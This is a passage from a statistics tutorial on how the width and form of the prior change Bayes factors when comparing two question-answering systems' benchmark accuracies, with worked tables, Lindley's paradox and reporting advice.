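The exponential reflects how much better H1 fits the observed gap than H0 does. It grows with τ but can't exceed exp(z²/2), which is about 36 here. The divisor √(1 + r), the penalty for a wide prior, grows without limit.

| Prior width τ, in points | Exponential | Divisor √(1 + r) | BF10 | Posterior mean of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
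| 1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 29 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 34 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 36 | 15 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 36 | 38 | 0.95 | 3.5 |

BF10 is above 3 for widths between about 1 and 15 points, and it falls below 1 at about 48 points. It peaks where 1 + r = z², which follows from setting the derivative of the formula to zero. For these scores, the peak is a BF10 of 8.2 at a width of 3.3 points, so no normal prior centred on zero reaches a threshold of 10. A width of 40 points gives a BF10 of 1.19, the same as the two uniform priors used earlier, under which the gap has a standard deviation of 41 points.

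A wide prior lowers BF10 because it spreads H1's probability over gaps far from the observed one. With τ at 50 points, gaps of more than 30 points have a prior probability of 55%, including nearly 5% for gaps of more than 100 points, which are impossible. Gaps within two standard errors of the observed one have only 4.2%. With τ at five points, their probability is 32%, which is 7.6 times as high, and BF10 is 7.7 times as large.

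A prior can also be too narrow. When τ is 1 point, a gap of 3.5 points is improbable even under H1. As τ approaches zero, H1 becomes indistinguishable from H0 and BF10 approaches 1.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in real data. The textbook chapter *Bayes factors* tests whether a brain response called the N400 depends on how predictable a word is. Widening the prior from 5 to 500 microvolts lowers the BF10 from 51 to 0.56 but barely changes the estimated effect, which goes from 2.33 to 2.37 microvolts.

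Nicenboim and Vasishth reanalysed reading times for two kinds of relative clause in Chinese, and a wide prior produced apparent evidence of no effect. Under their widest prior, differences of up to 1.3 seconds are unremarkable, although the average reading time was about half a second. This prior gives a BF01 of 15.7. Priors scaled to differences of around 200 and 100 milliseconds give 3.6 and 2.1. At a threshold of 3, the result with the narrowest prior is inconclusive, although the estimated effect is nearly the same with all three.

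### The most that any prior can give

The marginal likelihood under H1 is an average of likelihoods, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The likelihood is largest when the true gap equals the observed gap, where it is exp(z²/2) times the likelihood at zero. BF10 for BERT and Reading Strategies therefore can't exceed about 36, whatever the shape of the prior. It reaches 36 only if the prior fixes the gap at its observed value, as in the earlier calculation. If the prior gives equal probability to equal leads in either direction, BF10 can reach only about 18.

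Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the inverse of this limit for several values of z. The corresponding limits on BF10 are about 7.4 for z = 2, 90 for z = 3 and 270,000 for z = 5, the level particle physicists usually require for a discovery. With a two-sided p-value of 0.05, BF10 can't exceed 6.8 under any prior, or 2.1 under a normal prior centred on zero. At a threshold of 3, a barely significant result therefore can't lead to the verdict "different" under a normal prior centred on zero, whatever the prior's width.

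The width affects the verdict less when the data are stronger. If the two systems had disagreed on only 500 questions, z would be 3.8. BF10 would then range from 23 to 195 for widths from 1 to 50 points, so even a threshold of 10 would give the verdict "different" at every width in that range.

### Why more data do not remove the effect

The posterior mean of the gap is d × r/(1 + r), which is close to d once τ is several times the standard error. Widening the prior beyond five points can change BERT's estimated lead by at most 0.23 points. With 100 times as many questions and the same observed gap, widening it from 5 to 50 points would change the estimate by only 0.0024 points.

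The Bayes factors do not converge in this way. On the longer test, BF10 would still be 7.8 times as large with the narrower prior. Schad and colleagues likewise warn that priors influence Bayes factors even when the data are strongly informative. Cousins expects this to surprise people who are used to Bayesian estimation, where the influence of the prior usually fades. He adds that the usual introduction may increase the surprise by presenting the Bayes factor as the number that multiplies the prior odds, which suggests that the subjective part has been separated out.

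The remaining factor of 7.8 makes no practical difference if the observed gap stays at 3.5 points, because both Bayes factors on the longer test then exceed 10¹⁵⁰. If the systems are equal, however, the evidence accumulates slowly, and the width of the prior greatly affects how many questions are needed. With identical scores, BF01 is √(1 + r), so reaching a given threshold takes 100 times as many questions with a width of five points as with 50.

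### Priors for different audiences

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues describe the prior as a compromise between the analyst's beliefs and those of the audience. They suggest the uniform prior, Beta(9, 3) for readers who expect accuracies near 75%, and Beta(3, 1.5) for readers who expect accuracies to vary widely around 67%. Their appendix mentions Beta(½, ½), which favours accuracies near 0 or 100%, and Beta(2, 2), which makes such extremes less likely.

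We calculated BF10 for each of the five. Under H1 the two systems' accuracies are independent draws from the prior, and under H0 both systems have the same accuracy, drawn once from that prior.

| Prior on accuracy | Standard deviation of the gap under H1, in points | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 50 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 41 | 1.2 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 32 | 1.5 |
| Beta(3, 1.5) | 28 | 2.1 |
| Beta(9, 3) | 17 | 3.1 |

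The posterior mean of the gap is 3.5 points under all five priors. At a Bayes factor threshold of 3, only readers who expect accuracies near 75% would conclude that the systems differ. The comparison is undecided under the other four priors, although the Bayes factor slightly favours equality under Beta(½, ½). These figures agree with Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, who rate the Bayes factor as "highly sensitive" to the prior and intervals based on the posterior as not sensitive.

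Each of these priors describes how accurate a typical question-answering system is. That description and the assumption that the two accuracies are independent determine the width of the prior on the gap, which nobody chose directly. As a result, even the best-informed prior is very wide, and under Beta(9, 3) a 17-point gap between two systems is only one standard deviation from zero.

Independent priors could produce a width of five points only if the audience already knew each system's accuracy to within about 3.5 points. For accuracies near 75%, that is as much information as about 150 test questions would provide. But people can be unsure whether a test is easy or hard and still expect two systems to get similar scores on it. Independent priors can't express this belief. (Placing the prior on the log-odds scale allows it, but raises problems of its own.)

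### Lindley's paradox and Bartlett's correction

Unlike the examples so far, which varied only the prior, *A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) keeps the prior fixed and varies the amount of data. In each case, the average of n measurements is only just significant at the 5% level. H0 has a prior probability of one half, and the other half is spread evenly over an interval. When the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the posterior probability of H0 is 0.16 for n = 10, 0.37 for n = 100, 0.50 for n = 300, 0.85 for n = 10,000 and 0.95 for n = 100,000. The p-value is 0.05 every time, so the same "significant" result can be evidence against H0 or strong evidence for it.

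The next table applies this to accuracy tests. In all of them, z is 2.68, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0074. The prior width is five points and the prior odds are even.

| Questions | Observed lead, in points | BF10 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,376 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 12% |
| 23,760 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 237,600 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 51% |
| 2,376,000 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 77% |

On a longer test, a smaller lead gives the same p-value. A lead of 0.35 points is improbable if the systems are exactly equal, but even more improbable under most of the gaps that H1 allows. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) retells an argument by the statistician Jack Good that makes the point without a prior. Someone who doubts H0 is asked to name a specific rival, such as a true lead of one point. With 237,600 questions, an observed lead of 0.35 points is about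 4,500 times as probable under equality as under a true lead of one point. Whatever rival they name, a long enough test can produce a result that is significant but closer to zero than to the rival.

Berger and Sellke (1987) state that, with a fixed prior and a fixed p-value, the posterior probability of H0 tends to 1 as the sample grows. Lindley illustrated this effect with a telepathy experiment in which guessing succeeds one time in five. He wrote that a barely significant result after 1,600 trials would raise the probability that telepathy does not exist from 50% to 95%. But his table gives 85% for 1,600 trials, and by his formula, reaching 95% would take about 16,900.

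Lindley's formula also omitted a term, as Bartlett (1957) pointed out within months in *A comment on D. V. Lindley's statistical paradox*. A uniform prior over an interval of length I has a density of 1/I, so BF01 is proportional to I. Lindley's figures are correct for an interval of length 1, but a longer interval raises the probability of H0, and an infinitely long one makes H0 certain whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". A gap in accuracy can't exceed 100 points in either direction, which limits the effect of the prior's width on the comparison of BERT and Reading Strategies. Even a flat prior over that whole range gives a BF01 of only 1.7. For quantities with no upper limit, such as response times, a wide enough prior can make BF01 arbitrarily large.

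Harold Jeffreys had found both effects by 1935, as Wagenmakers and Ly document. His first published Bayes factor test compared two proportions using uniform priors, and its formula gave the BF01 of 0.84 for BERT and Reading Strategies. He noted that the number of standard errors needed to favour a difference increases with the sample size, and that with an unlimited range of possible values, no amount of data could establish a difference.

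Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, complains that statisticians often confuse Lindley's result, which concerns more data, with Bartlett's, which concerns a vaguer prior. They are easy to confuse because more data and a wider prior both increase r, the ratio of τ² to s². Multiplying the number of questions by 100 while holding z fixed has the same effect on BF10 as making the prior ten times as wide, which is why 0.95 appears in both tables. With a narrower prior, Lindley's conflict still occurs, but it takes more questions to appear.

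Jeffreys thought that such conflicts would be very rare in practice, and Lovric disagrees. Lovric calculates that, under a normal prior as wide as the standard deviation of a single observation, it takes 16,816 observations for a p-value of 0.05 to coexist with a 95% probability of H0. Milder conflicts need far fewer observations. On a test as long as ARC-Easy, a barely significant lead of 2.6 points supports equality under any normal prior wider than about 8.5 points.

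Lovric calls that prior a principled default. For the gap between BERT and Reading Strategies, though, it would be 64 points wide, and BF01 would be 1.35, which favours equality.

Bartlett suggested shrinking the width of the prior in proportion to 1/√n, because people who expect small effects plan larger experiments. Wagenmakers and Ly object that H0 could then never gain convincing support. In the formula above, r would stay the same however long the test was. If r stayed at 14.3, its value for ARC-Easy with a prior width of five points, BF01 could never exceed 3.9. They add that researchers also collect large samples for reasons unrelated to the expected effect, such as funding or convenience. The sizes of many benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, are likewise unrelated to the effect a researcher expects.

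Lovric proposes replacing exact equality with a range of negligible gaps. This resolves the conflict with significance tests, provided they also test whether the gap is negligible, but the verdict still depends on the prior width. With a margin of one point, the data favour a larger gap by a factor of 5.2 if τ is five points, but favour a gap within the margin by a factor of 1.7 if τ is 50 points.

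### Defect or merit?

Sinharay and Stern (2002), in *On the Sensitivity of Bayes Factors to the Prior Distributions*, argue for investigating the dependence on the prior in each analysis. They propose a graphical method for doing so and find it extremely useful when one hypothesis is a special case of the other, as the hypothesis of exact equality is here. Nicenboim and Vasishth note that weakly informative priors hardly affect the posterior in reasonably large samples, whereas the Bayes factor is sensitive to the prior, for which they cite Liu and Aitkin's 2008 paper, *Bayes factors: Prior sensitivity and model generalizability*. They add that some authors consider this sensitivity a liability.

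Defenders of the Bayes factor reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis. "The systems differ" does not predict any particular test result until someone says how large the difference may be. "They typically differ by about 5 points" and "they typically differ by about 50 points" are separate claims, and defenders argue that a measure of evidence should score them differently when one predicts the data better. For BERT and Reading Strategies, the data favour the 5-point claim over the 50-point claim by 7.7 to 1.

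Jeffreys had a related argument, which Wagenmakers and Ly consider underappreciated. H0 specifies a single value in advance, whereas H1 allows a range from which the analyst picks the value that fits best. The prior corrects for that selection. Suppose that under H1 the gap could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points with equal probability. It would then have a 2.64/200, or 1.3%, chance of lying within one standard error of zero. An observed gap that small would be a coincidence under H1 but not under H0. Without such a correction, the best-fitting version of H1 would always do at least as well as H0, and no data could support equality.

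Both arguments assume that the prior represents what somebody expects. This is realistic where researchers have a theory or earlier results. The chapter *Bayes factors*, for example, bases its 5-microvolt prior on the usual variability of the N400 signal and on the sizes of published effects in psycholinguistics. A narrow prior can also represent a developer's promise that a compressed model will stay within a point of the original.

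Papers that evaluate machine-learning systems rarely have anything comparable. A paper that introduces a question-answering system usually claims that the system is better than earlier ones, without a theory of how much better it should be. The width then comes from a software default or from a prior chosen for another purpose, such as the uniform prior on accuracy. The defence fails here, because the Bayes factor penalises H1 for predictions that nobody made, such as a 50-point gap on ARC-Easy between two language models of the same generation.

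The chapter reports Uri Simonsohn's criticism that a Bayes factor can support H0 against a very specific alternative when the researchers only knew the direction of the effect. For a paper that claims only a direction, the Bayes factor for direction is a better match and depends less on the width of the prior. The evidence that BERT rather than Reading Strategies is the better system is 207 to 1 when τ is 5 points and 269 to 1 when τ is 50, though it falls to 18 to 1 when τ is 1. The abstract of *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* similarly reports that tests of a null hypothesis are sensitive to the scale of the prior, whereas tests of "informative" hypotheses, such as an ordering of several averages, are not. It also reports that the recommended default scales for four kinds of Bayes factor usually bias the result for or against H0.

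A wide default prior helps a paper that claims equality. Suppose a developer wants to show that a cheap model is as good as an expensive one, and each answers 17 of 24 questions correctly. With uniform priors on the two accuracies, BF01 is 3.2, which counts as moderate evidence of equality on the usual scale, even though the data are compatible with a true gap of 25 points in either direction. With a prior width of five points, BF01 is 1.07.

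## Why the form of the prior matters near the top of a benchmark

The scale on which a prior is placed, accuracy or log-odds, matters most when both systems get nearly everything right. If two systems each answer all 100 questions of an easy benchmark correctly, a uniform prior on each accuracy gives a BF01 of 50.75, which is strong evidence that they are equally good. The other common default, which places the priors on log-odds, gives a BF01 of 1.40, which leaves the comparison undecided. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) describes this disagreement and traces its source.

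### Two default priors

The first default, used earlier, puts independent beta priors on the two accuracies, usually uniform ones. Learning one accuracy therefore doesn't change what we believe about the other.

The second default uses the log-odds introduced earlier. BERT got 1,721 questions right and 655 wrong, so its odds of a correct answer are 1,721 / 655 = 2.63 and its log-odds are ln 2.63 = 0.97. Reading Strategies has log-odds of 0.80, and the difference is 0.17. The model describes both systems with two numbers, their average log-odds β and the difference ψ:

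log-odds of the first system = β + ψ/2

log-odds of the second system = β − ψ/2

H0 sets ψ to zero. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) provides software for this test, based on a 1992 paper by Kass and Vaidyanathan. By default, β and ψ each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gronau and colleagues chose that width for ψ because it covers a wide range of reasonable differences without being so vague that it unduly favours H0. Since both systems share β, a high accuracy for one raises the expected accuracy of the other under H1.

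### Equal scores at different levels

Dablander and colleagues simulated two groups with 100 trials each and equal numbers of successes. The first and last rows of the table are their results, and we calculated the middle two rows.

| Correct answers by each system, out of 100 | BF01, independent uniform priors | BF01, log-odds default |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.70 | 3.67 |
| 90 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 99 | 25 | 1.5 |
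| 100 | 50.75 | 1.40 |

When each system gets 50 answers correct, both defaults give moderate support for equality. As the scores rise, the evidence for equality grows under one default and shrinks under the other. The table would look the same for scores near zero, because both defaults treat right and wrong answers symmetrically.

The same thing happens with published data. Dablander and colleagues applied both tests to 39 null results from a medical journal. The median BF01 was 12.30 with independent priors and 4.79 with the log-odds default, so the typical result passes a threshold of 10 only with independent priors.

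### Where the disagreement comes from

Suppose the first system has scored 100 out of 100 and the second has not yet taken the test. Under H0, the second system has the same accuracy, which is probably very high. With a uniform prior on that shared accuracy, the probability that the second system also scores 100 is 101/201, or about 50%. Under H1 with independent uniform priors, the first score is irrelevant and every score from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so the probability of a perfect score is 1/101. If the second system does score 100, the data favour H0 by a factor of (101/201) / (1/101) = 50.75.

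If the first system had scored 50, H0 would have predicted the second score less precisely. It would give a score of exactly 50 a probability of only 5.6%, while H1 would still give it 1/101, so the ratio would be 5.70.

With the log-odds default, H1 also predicts that the second system will do well. How close it predicts the two scores will be depends on how high they are, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in accuracy. In an example from Dablander and colleagues, a rise from 5% to 10% is a step of 0.75 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 55% is a step of only 0.20. By symmetry, a rise from 90% to 95% is also a step of 0.75. A difference of 1 in log-odds is worth about 24 points when the two accuracies are centred on 50%, but only about 2 points near 98%. H1 therefore predicts small gaps near the top of a benchmark, so a tie there hardly distinguishes it from H0.

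The data are also less informative on this scale. For equal scores, the log-odds BF01 is approximately √(1 + 1/s²), where s is the standard error of the estimated difference in log-odds. With 50 correct answers each, s is 0.28 and BF01 is 3.67. With two perfect scores, s is about 1, so the test measures the difference no more precisely than the prior had already specified it. (The usual standard error of an accuracy is no help here. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it shrinks to zero when a system gets everything right, wrongly suggesting certainty.)

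Dablander and colleagues found that the log-odds transformation produces this pattern, and that making the two rates dependent is not enough to produce it. For example, a simple dependent prior could make the first accuracy uniform and the second equally likely to lie anywhere within 20 points of it, cut off at 0 and 100%. Two scores of 50 then give a BF01 of 2.3, and two perfect scores give about 11. The evidence for equality still grows towards the top, because this H1 allows gaps of up to 20 points even between two excellent systems.

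### When the verdicts are opposite

The choice of prior matters less for BERT and Reading Strategies, which are far from the ceiling. The log-odds default gives a BF10 of 2.26 and the uniform default gives 1.19, both inconclusive at a threshold of 3. Here the log-odds prior differs from the uniform one mainly in being narrower. At accuracies near 71%, its width corresponds to about 20 points, and a normal prior of that width on the accuracy gap itself gave a BF10 of 2.3 in the previous section.

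In large samples with fairly wide priors, changing the prior multiplies BF10 by roughly the ratio of the new prior's density to the old one's at the observed estimate (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026, *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*). The log-odds default puts about twice as much density on gaps near 3.5 points as the uniform default does, and its BF10 is 1.9 times as large. The approximation fails for two perfect scores because their estimated log-odds are infinite.

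Dablander and colleagues also reanalysed an aspirin trial for which the two tests give opposite results. The Bayes factor is 19.78 to 1 in favour of no effect with independent priors, but 5.36 to 1 in favour of an effect with the log-odds default.

A benchmark can produce the same contradiction. Suppose two newer systems answer the 2,376 questions of ARC-Easy, and one makes 12 errors while the other makes 28, for accuracies of 99.5% and 98.8%. Uniform priors give a BF01 of 5.9, in favour of equality, while the log-odds default gives a BF10 of 4.5, in favour of a difference. Both pass a threshold of 3. Uniform priors favour equality because the gap of 0.7 points is tiny compared with the average gap of 33 points that they imply under H1. The log-odds prior favours a difference because the second system makes more than twice as many errors as the first, which is typical under that prior for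 two systems near 99%.

Comparisons like this are common because many benchmarks no longer separate the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models have statistically indistinguishable scores close to the highest score observed. It rates 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on how the paper measures uncertainty, since it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. When the full number was used, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The highest observed score on a saturated benchmark may also be well below 100%, which makes the problem described here milder.

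*SimGuide* (2026) reports a clearer ceiling effect on a benchmark for agents that plan around a user's preferences. The benchmark distinguished the methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, but in only two with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, where several methods got perfect scores on most tasks. The paper treats the failure to separate the methods as a limit of the benchmark. A Bayes factor with independent uniform priors would tend to favor the hypothesis that the tied methods are equally good.

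### How a sensitivity check can miss the problem

Analysts often recompute a Bayes factor under several priors to see how much the choice matters. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the usual procedure of varying the parameters of one prior distribution. Dablander and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because every prior in the check belongs to the same family. The next table gives an example with two scores of 100 out of 100.

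| Prior | BF01 |
|---|---|
| Independent Beta(½, ½) | 13 |
| Independent uniform | 51 |
| Independent Beta(9, 3) | 190 |
| Independent Beta(2, 2) | 450 |
| Log-odds, ψ with standard deviation ½ | 1.1 |
| Log-odds, ψ with standard deviation 1 | 1.4 |
| Log-odds, ψ with standard deviation 2 | 2.2 |

All four beta priors lead to the conclusion that the systems are "equal", even at a threshold of 10, whereas all three log-odds priors leave the comparison undecided. An analyst who tried only one of these two families might call the result robust.

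The form of the prior matters less far from the ceiling, but it can still move a result across a threshold. Gronau and colleagues reanalysed a trial of progesterone for preventing miscarriage, with about 2,000 women in each group, in which 74.7% of women on the drug and 72.5% of those on a placebo had live births. Their default analysis favours "no effect" over "a benefit" by about 2 to 1. They then varied the mean and width of the prior on ψ and found weak evidence throughout. That check did not include independent uniform priors, which give 4.1 to 1.

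By contrast, Dablander and colleagues found that the posterior intervals from the two models barely differed. For two perfect scores out of 100, the 95% interval for the gap extends just under three points either side of zero under both defaults. Existing evaluation tools use both kinds of prior. Bowyer and colleagues recommend intervals based on independent uniform priors. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that models right-or-wrong answers on the log-odds scale, because this was computationally more reliable than the beta version. Both use their models for intervals, where the choice of prior makes little difference, but Bayes factors computed with the same priors could lead to very different conclusions.

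### Which default suits an evaluation

Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds version as the default. Hoffmann, Hofman and Wagenmakers follow that advice in their tutorial *Bayesian Tests of Two Proportions* (2022) and argue that independent priors are rarely realistic. They quote an example from Howard (1998) about a virus in English and Scottish cattle. If someone learns that 80% of English cows are infected, independent uniform priors imply an 80% probability that the English rate is higher than the Scottish rate. Most people would expect the Scottish rate to be near 80% too, and about equally likely to be above or below it. The same objection applies to two systems scored on the same benchmark.

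The standard settings only partly meet this objection. By our calculation, someone who uses the log-odds default and learns that one rate is 80% should still put the probability that it is the higher rate at 73%. The prior on β is centred on an accuracy of 50% and treats accuracies above 98% as almost impossible. On an easy benchmark, a score of 100 out of 100 by the first system favours "the systems differ" by 3.2 to 1 before the second has answered anything, because H1 gives extreme accuracies more probability than H0 does. Centring β on 4, an accuracy of about 98%, almost removes this effect. BF01 for two perfect scores is then 1.1, so the comparison remains undecided.

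A weakness of the log-odds default is that perfect scores are almost never enough to conclude that two systems are equal. If both systems answered 10,000 questions without an error, BF01 would be only about 1.7, compared with about 5,000 under uniform priors. Such a low value is reasonable if it matters whether a system fails once in 100,000 questions or once in a million. If only gaps of a percentage point or more matter, the data already rule them out, as a test of practical equivalence would show.

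The paired Bayes factor can be computed when the answers to individual questions are available. Two systems with perfect scores never disagree, so their paired Bayes factor is exactly 1 for any value of a. For the systems with 12 and 28 errors, a uniform prior on φ gives a BF10 of at least 4.8, and more if they missed some of the same questions. Both results are close to the log-odds ones, because the paired Bayes factor also depends on how the errors are divided between the systems rather than on the gap in points. For systems near the top of a benchmark, the log-odds version is therefore the better of the two defaults, provided that its prior on β is centred on a realistic accuracy.

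## Choosing, checking and reporting the prior

In 2018 few people working on language systems had to choose such a prior, because hardly anyone in the field used Bayes factors. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues checked 439 conference papers from that year and found that 73 used p-values, six used confidence intervals and none used Bayes factors, so more than 80% used none of these methods. They also sent a survey to about 450 researchers. Only 55 answered, and most of them could not define a Bayes factor, even though they may well have been more interested in statistics than those who did not answer.

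No comparable count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, but recent papers give some idea of current practice. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) uses McNemar's test and confidence intervals. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) is Bayesian but reports posterior probabilities instead of Bayes factors. A checklist for authors, reproduced in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), has an item on reporting error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests that does not mention priors.

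The 2026 sycophancy audit by Gupta and colleagues reports Bayes factors without giving the prior. Three other 2026 papers that report them, on public opinion, robot mapping and reading, state their priors and choose the width in different ways, described below. These four examples can't show how common either practice is.

### Giving the width a meaning

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues suggest choosing a prior that has a clear meaning and that an author can defend to readers, rather than a "vague" one. To compare two question-answering systems, an author could base the prior's width τ on how far apart successive systems have usually been on similar benchmarks.

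We can estimate the prior width τ from past results. Each observed gap has a variance of τ² + s², where s is its standard error, so τ² is roughly the average squared gap minus s². In an invented example, eight earlier pairs of systems differed by 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 points, each with a standard error of 1.3. The average squared gap is 25.5, so τ is √(25.5 − 1.7) = 4.9 points, close to the five points used earlier. With only eight gaps, the estimate is imprecise, and a 95% interval for τ runs from about 3 to 10 points. For BERT and Reading Strategies, BF10 is between 4 and 8.3 throughout that interval, so any τ within it gives a verdict of "different" at a threshold of 3.

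Readers could still dispute the list of gaps, because researchers tend to publish a new system when it beats the old one, so large gaps are probably over-represented. A reader who sees the two systems as minor variations on one design might expect a typical gap of one point, which gives a BF10 of 2.9 and leaves the comparison undecided. Schad and colleagues describe a similar bias in psychology, where small studies tend to be published when their estimates are too large. They advise using past results for the order of magnitude and widening the prior to allow for such problems.

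*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) bases its prior on a "small but meaningful" effect, defined as one-eighth of the outcome's scale. For accuracy, which runs from 0 to 100%, this rule would give a width of 12.5 points and a BF10 of 3.6 in our example. However, the smallest effect that matters may differ from the effect size expected under H1. A hospital might care about a difference of half a point between two systems even if such systems usually differ by five points.

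The same objection applies to *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), which compares two ways of combining a robot's sensor readings into a map. It sets the prior width equal to the margin for practical equivalence. A normal prior with that standard deviation puts 68% of its probability inside the margin, which makes a negligible difference about twice as likely as a larger one before any data are seen. The paper reports a BF01 above one million for five comparisons and concludes that no reasonable prior would change the result. This is plausible for such large values, but a BF10 of 7.3 is too small to support the same conclusion.

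We can also use earlier results to decide where to centre the prior. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, BERT scored 48.3% and Reading Strategies 42.3%, a gap of 6.0 points with a standard error of about 2.1. If we use the gap and its standard error as the mean and standard deviation of the prior for ARC-Easy, BF10 is about 12, higher than any normal prior centred on zero can give. But this prior assumes that the gap is the same on easy and hard questions, and the Bayes factor now tests a more specific claim, that BERT leads by about six points.

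Schad and colleagues found a similar result in a study of agreement attraction, in which a distracting noun makes people read an ungrammatical verb faster. A review of earlier studies estimated the speed-up at 22 milliseconds. BF10 was about 6.5 with a prior centred near that value, but never reached 3 with priors centred on zero. Schad and colleagues point out that the review included the study they were analysing, so their informed prior used the same data twice. For the same reason, a prior based on past gaps between systems should leave out the comparison being tested.

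### What to conclude from a curve

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also suggest reporting the result for each of several reasonable priors. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) do this for three prior widths in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*. They tested whether a word's similarity in meaning to the preceding text affects reading beyond how predictable the word is. They measured this similarity in ten ways using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and tested each measure against reading times and the N400 brain response. Only two of the 20 analyses gave any evidence for an effect, and it was anecdotal. In their abstract, they call the results from one kind of embedding "reliable", which seems too strong for Bayes factors below 3.

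Testing only three prior widths can miss the point where the conclusion changes, so a plotted curve is better. Schad and colleagues calculated Bayes factors at ten widths for each of ten data sets on agreement attraction. At the widest, nine data sets gave at least moderate evidence *against* the effect. That width corresponds to a difference of about 330 milliseconds, 15 times the effect in the review. When they combined the data sets, BF10 exceeded 100 in favour of an effect. The individual studies had given evidence against an effect of hundreds of milliseconds, which a careless reader could have mistaken for evidence of no effect.

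If the curve crosses a threshold, the verdict depends on which widths are reasonable. Authors should therefore choose a range of widths before seeing the results, and report a verdict only if it holds throughout that range. For BERT and Reading Strategies, widths of 2 to 10 points give a BF10 between 4.4 and 8.2, so the verdict is "different" at a threshold of 3 and "undecided" at 10. Extending the range to 20 points lowers the minimum BF10 to 2.3, so the verdict becomes "undecided" at both thresholds. Authors can still report that the data favour a difference by at least 3 to 1 for anyone who expects typical gaps of 2 to 15 points. They should not give special weight to the highest point of the curve, because the data determine where it falls. When scores are near the top of a benchmark, authors also need a second curve for priors on the log-odds scale.

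### Letting some of the questions set the prior

Researchers who can't agree on a width for the prior can start with uniform priors, update both hypotheses on a small subset of the test questions, and use the resulting posteriors as priors when computing the Bayes factor on the remaining questions. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also list this option.

The effect is large even for a tiny subset. For the third column below, we assume that each system is as accurate on the subset as on the whole test, to the nearest question.

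| Share of questions used | Questions | BF10 from the rest, if the subset mirrors the test | Average BF10 over random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 24 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 119 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 238 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

The Bayes factor for the whole test is the product of two Bayes factors, one for the subset and one for the rest given the subset. With uniform priors, a subset of 24 questions on which each system answers 17 correctly favours equality by 3.2 to 1, mainly because H1 gives substantial probability to very large gaps. If those 24 questions are used only to set the prior, they no longer count as evidence, and BF10 rises from 1.19 to 1.19 × 3.2 = 3.8. They also reduce the standard deviation of the gap under H1 from 41 points to about 13, and 119 questions would reduce it to about 6.

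Making the subset larger eventually wastes evidence, because fewer questions are left for the comparison itself. If half the questions were used to form the prior, BF10 would fall back to about 4.2. The result also depends on which questions are in the subset. If the two systems' errors are independent, about one in five random choices of 238 questions would give a BF10 below 3. An author who tried several subsets could therefore report only the one whose result suited them best.

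Two established methods avoid relying on a single subset. As Baskurt and Evans note, O'Hagan introduced the fractional Bayes factor in 1995, and Berger and Pericchi introduced the intrinsic Bayes factor in 1996. The fractional version uses no subset and forms the prior from the full likelihood raised to a small power, such as 0.05. This has roughly the same effect as using a subset that mirrors the test perfectly. Powers of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 give BF10 values of 3.6, 6.8 and 8.0. The intrinsic version averages over many subsets, usually the smallest that give a usable prior. The last column of the table applies the same idea to larger subsets. Its values are lower because some random subsets show a much larger gap than the remaining questions do.

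The intrinsic priors that Consonni and La Rocca use replace the real subset with imaginary data generated under H0, so no real questions are used up and the author can't pick a favourable subset. In all these methods, someone still has to choose the size of the subset, the power or the amount of imaginary data, and should do so before the test, as with the choice of a width.

### Checking what a default assumes

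Authors who use a default prior don't have to choose its width, but they are still assuming one. Jeffrey Rouder and co-workers, who proposed a popular set of default priors, warn that principled inference "cannot be performed by rigid adherence to defaults" (quoted by Schad and colleagues).

A prior predictive check shows what a default prior assumes in terms that are easier to judge than a standard deviation. The analyst draws accuracies or gaps from the prior, simulates test results from them and checks whether those results look realistic. The table shows the size of either system's lead that different priors predict on a test with as many questions as ARC-Easy.

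| Prior under H1 | Leads under 2 points | Leads over 10 points | Leads over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each accuracy | 4% | 81% | 49% |
| Normal gap, τ = 20 points | 8% | 62% | 13% |
| Normal gap, τ = 5 points | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Normal gap, τ = 1 point | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who knows the field can reject the first row without knowing any statistics, because two language models of the same generation seldom differ by more than 30 points on school science questions, and uniform priors predict a gap that large in about half of all tests. The choice between one point and five is harder and depends on how similar the systems are.

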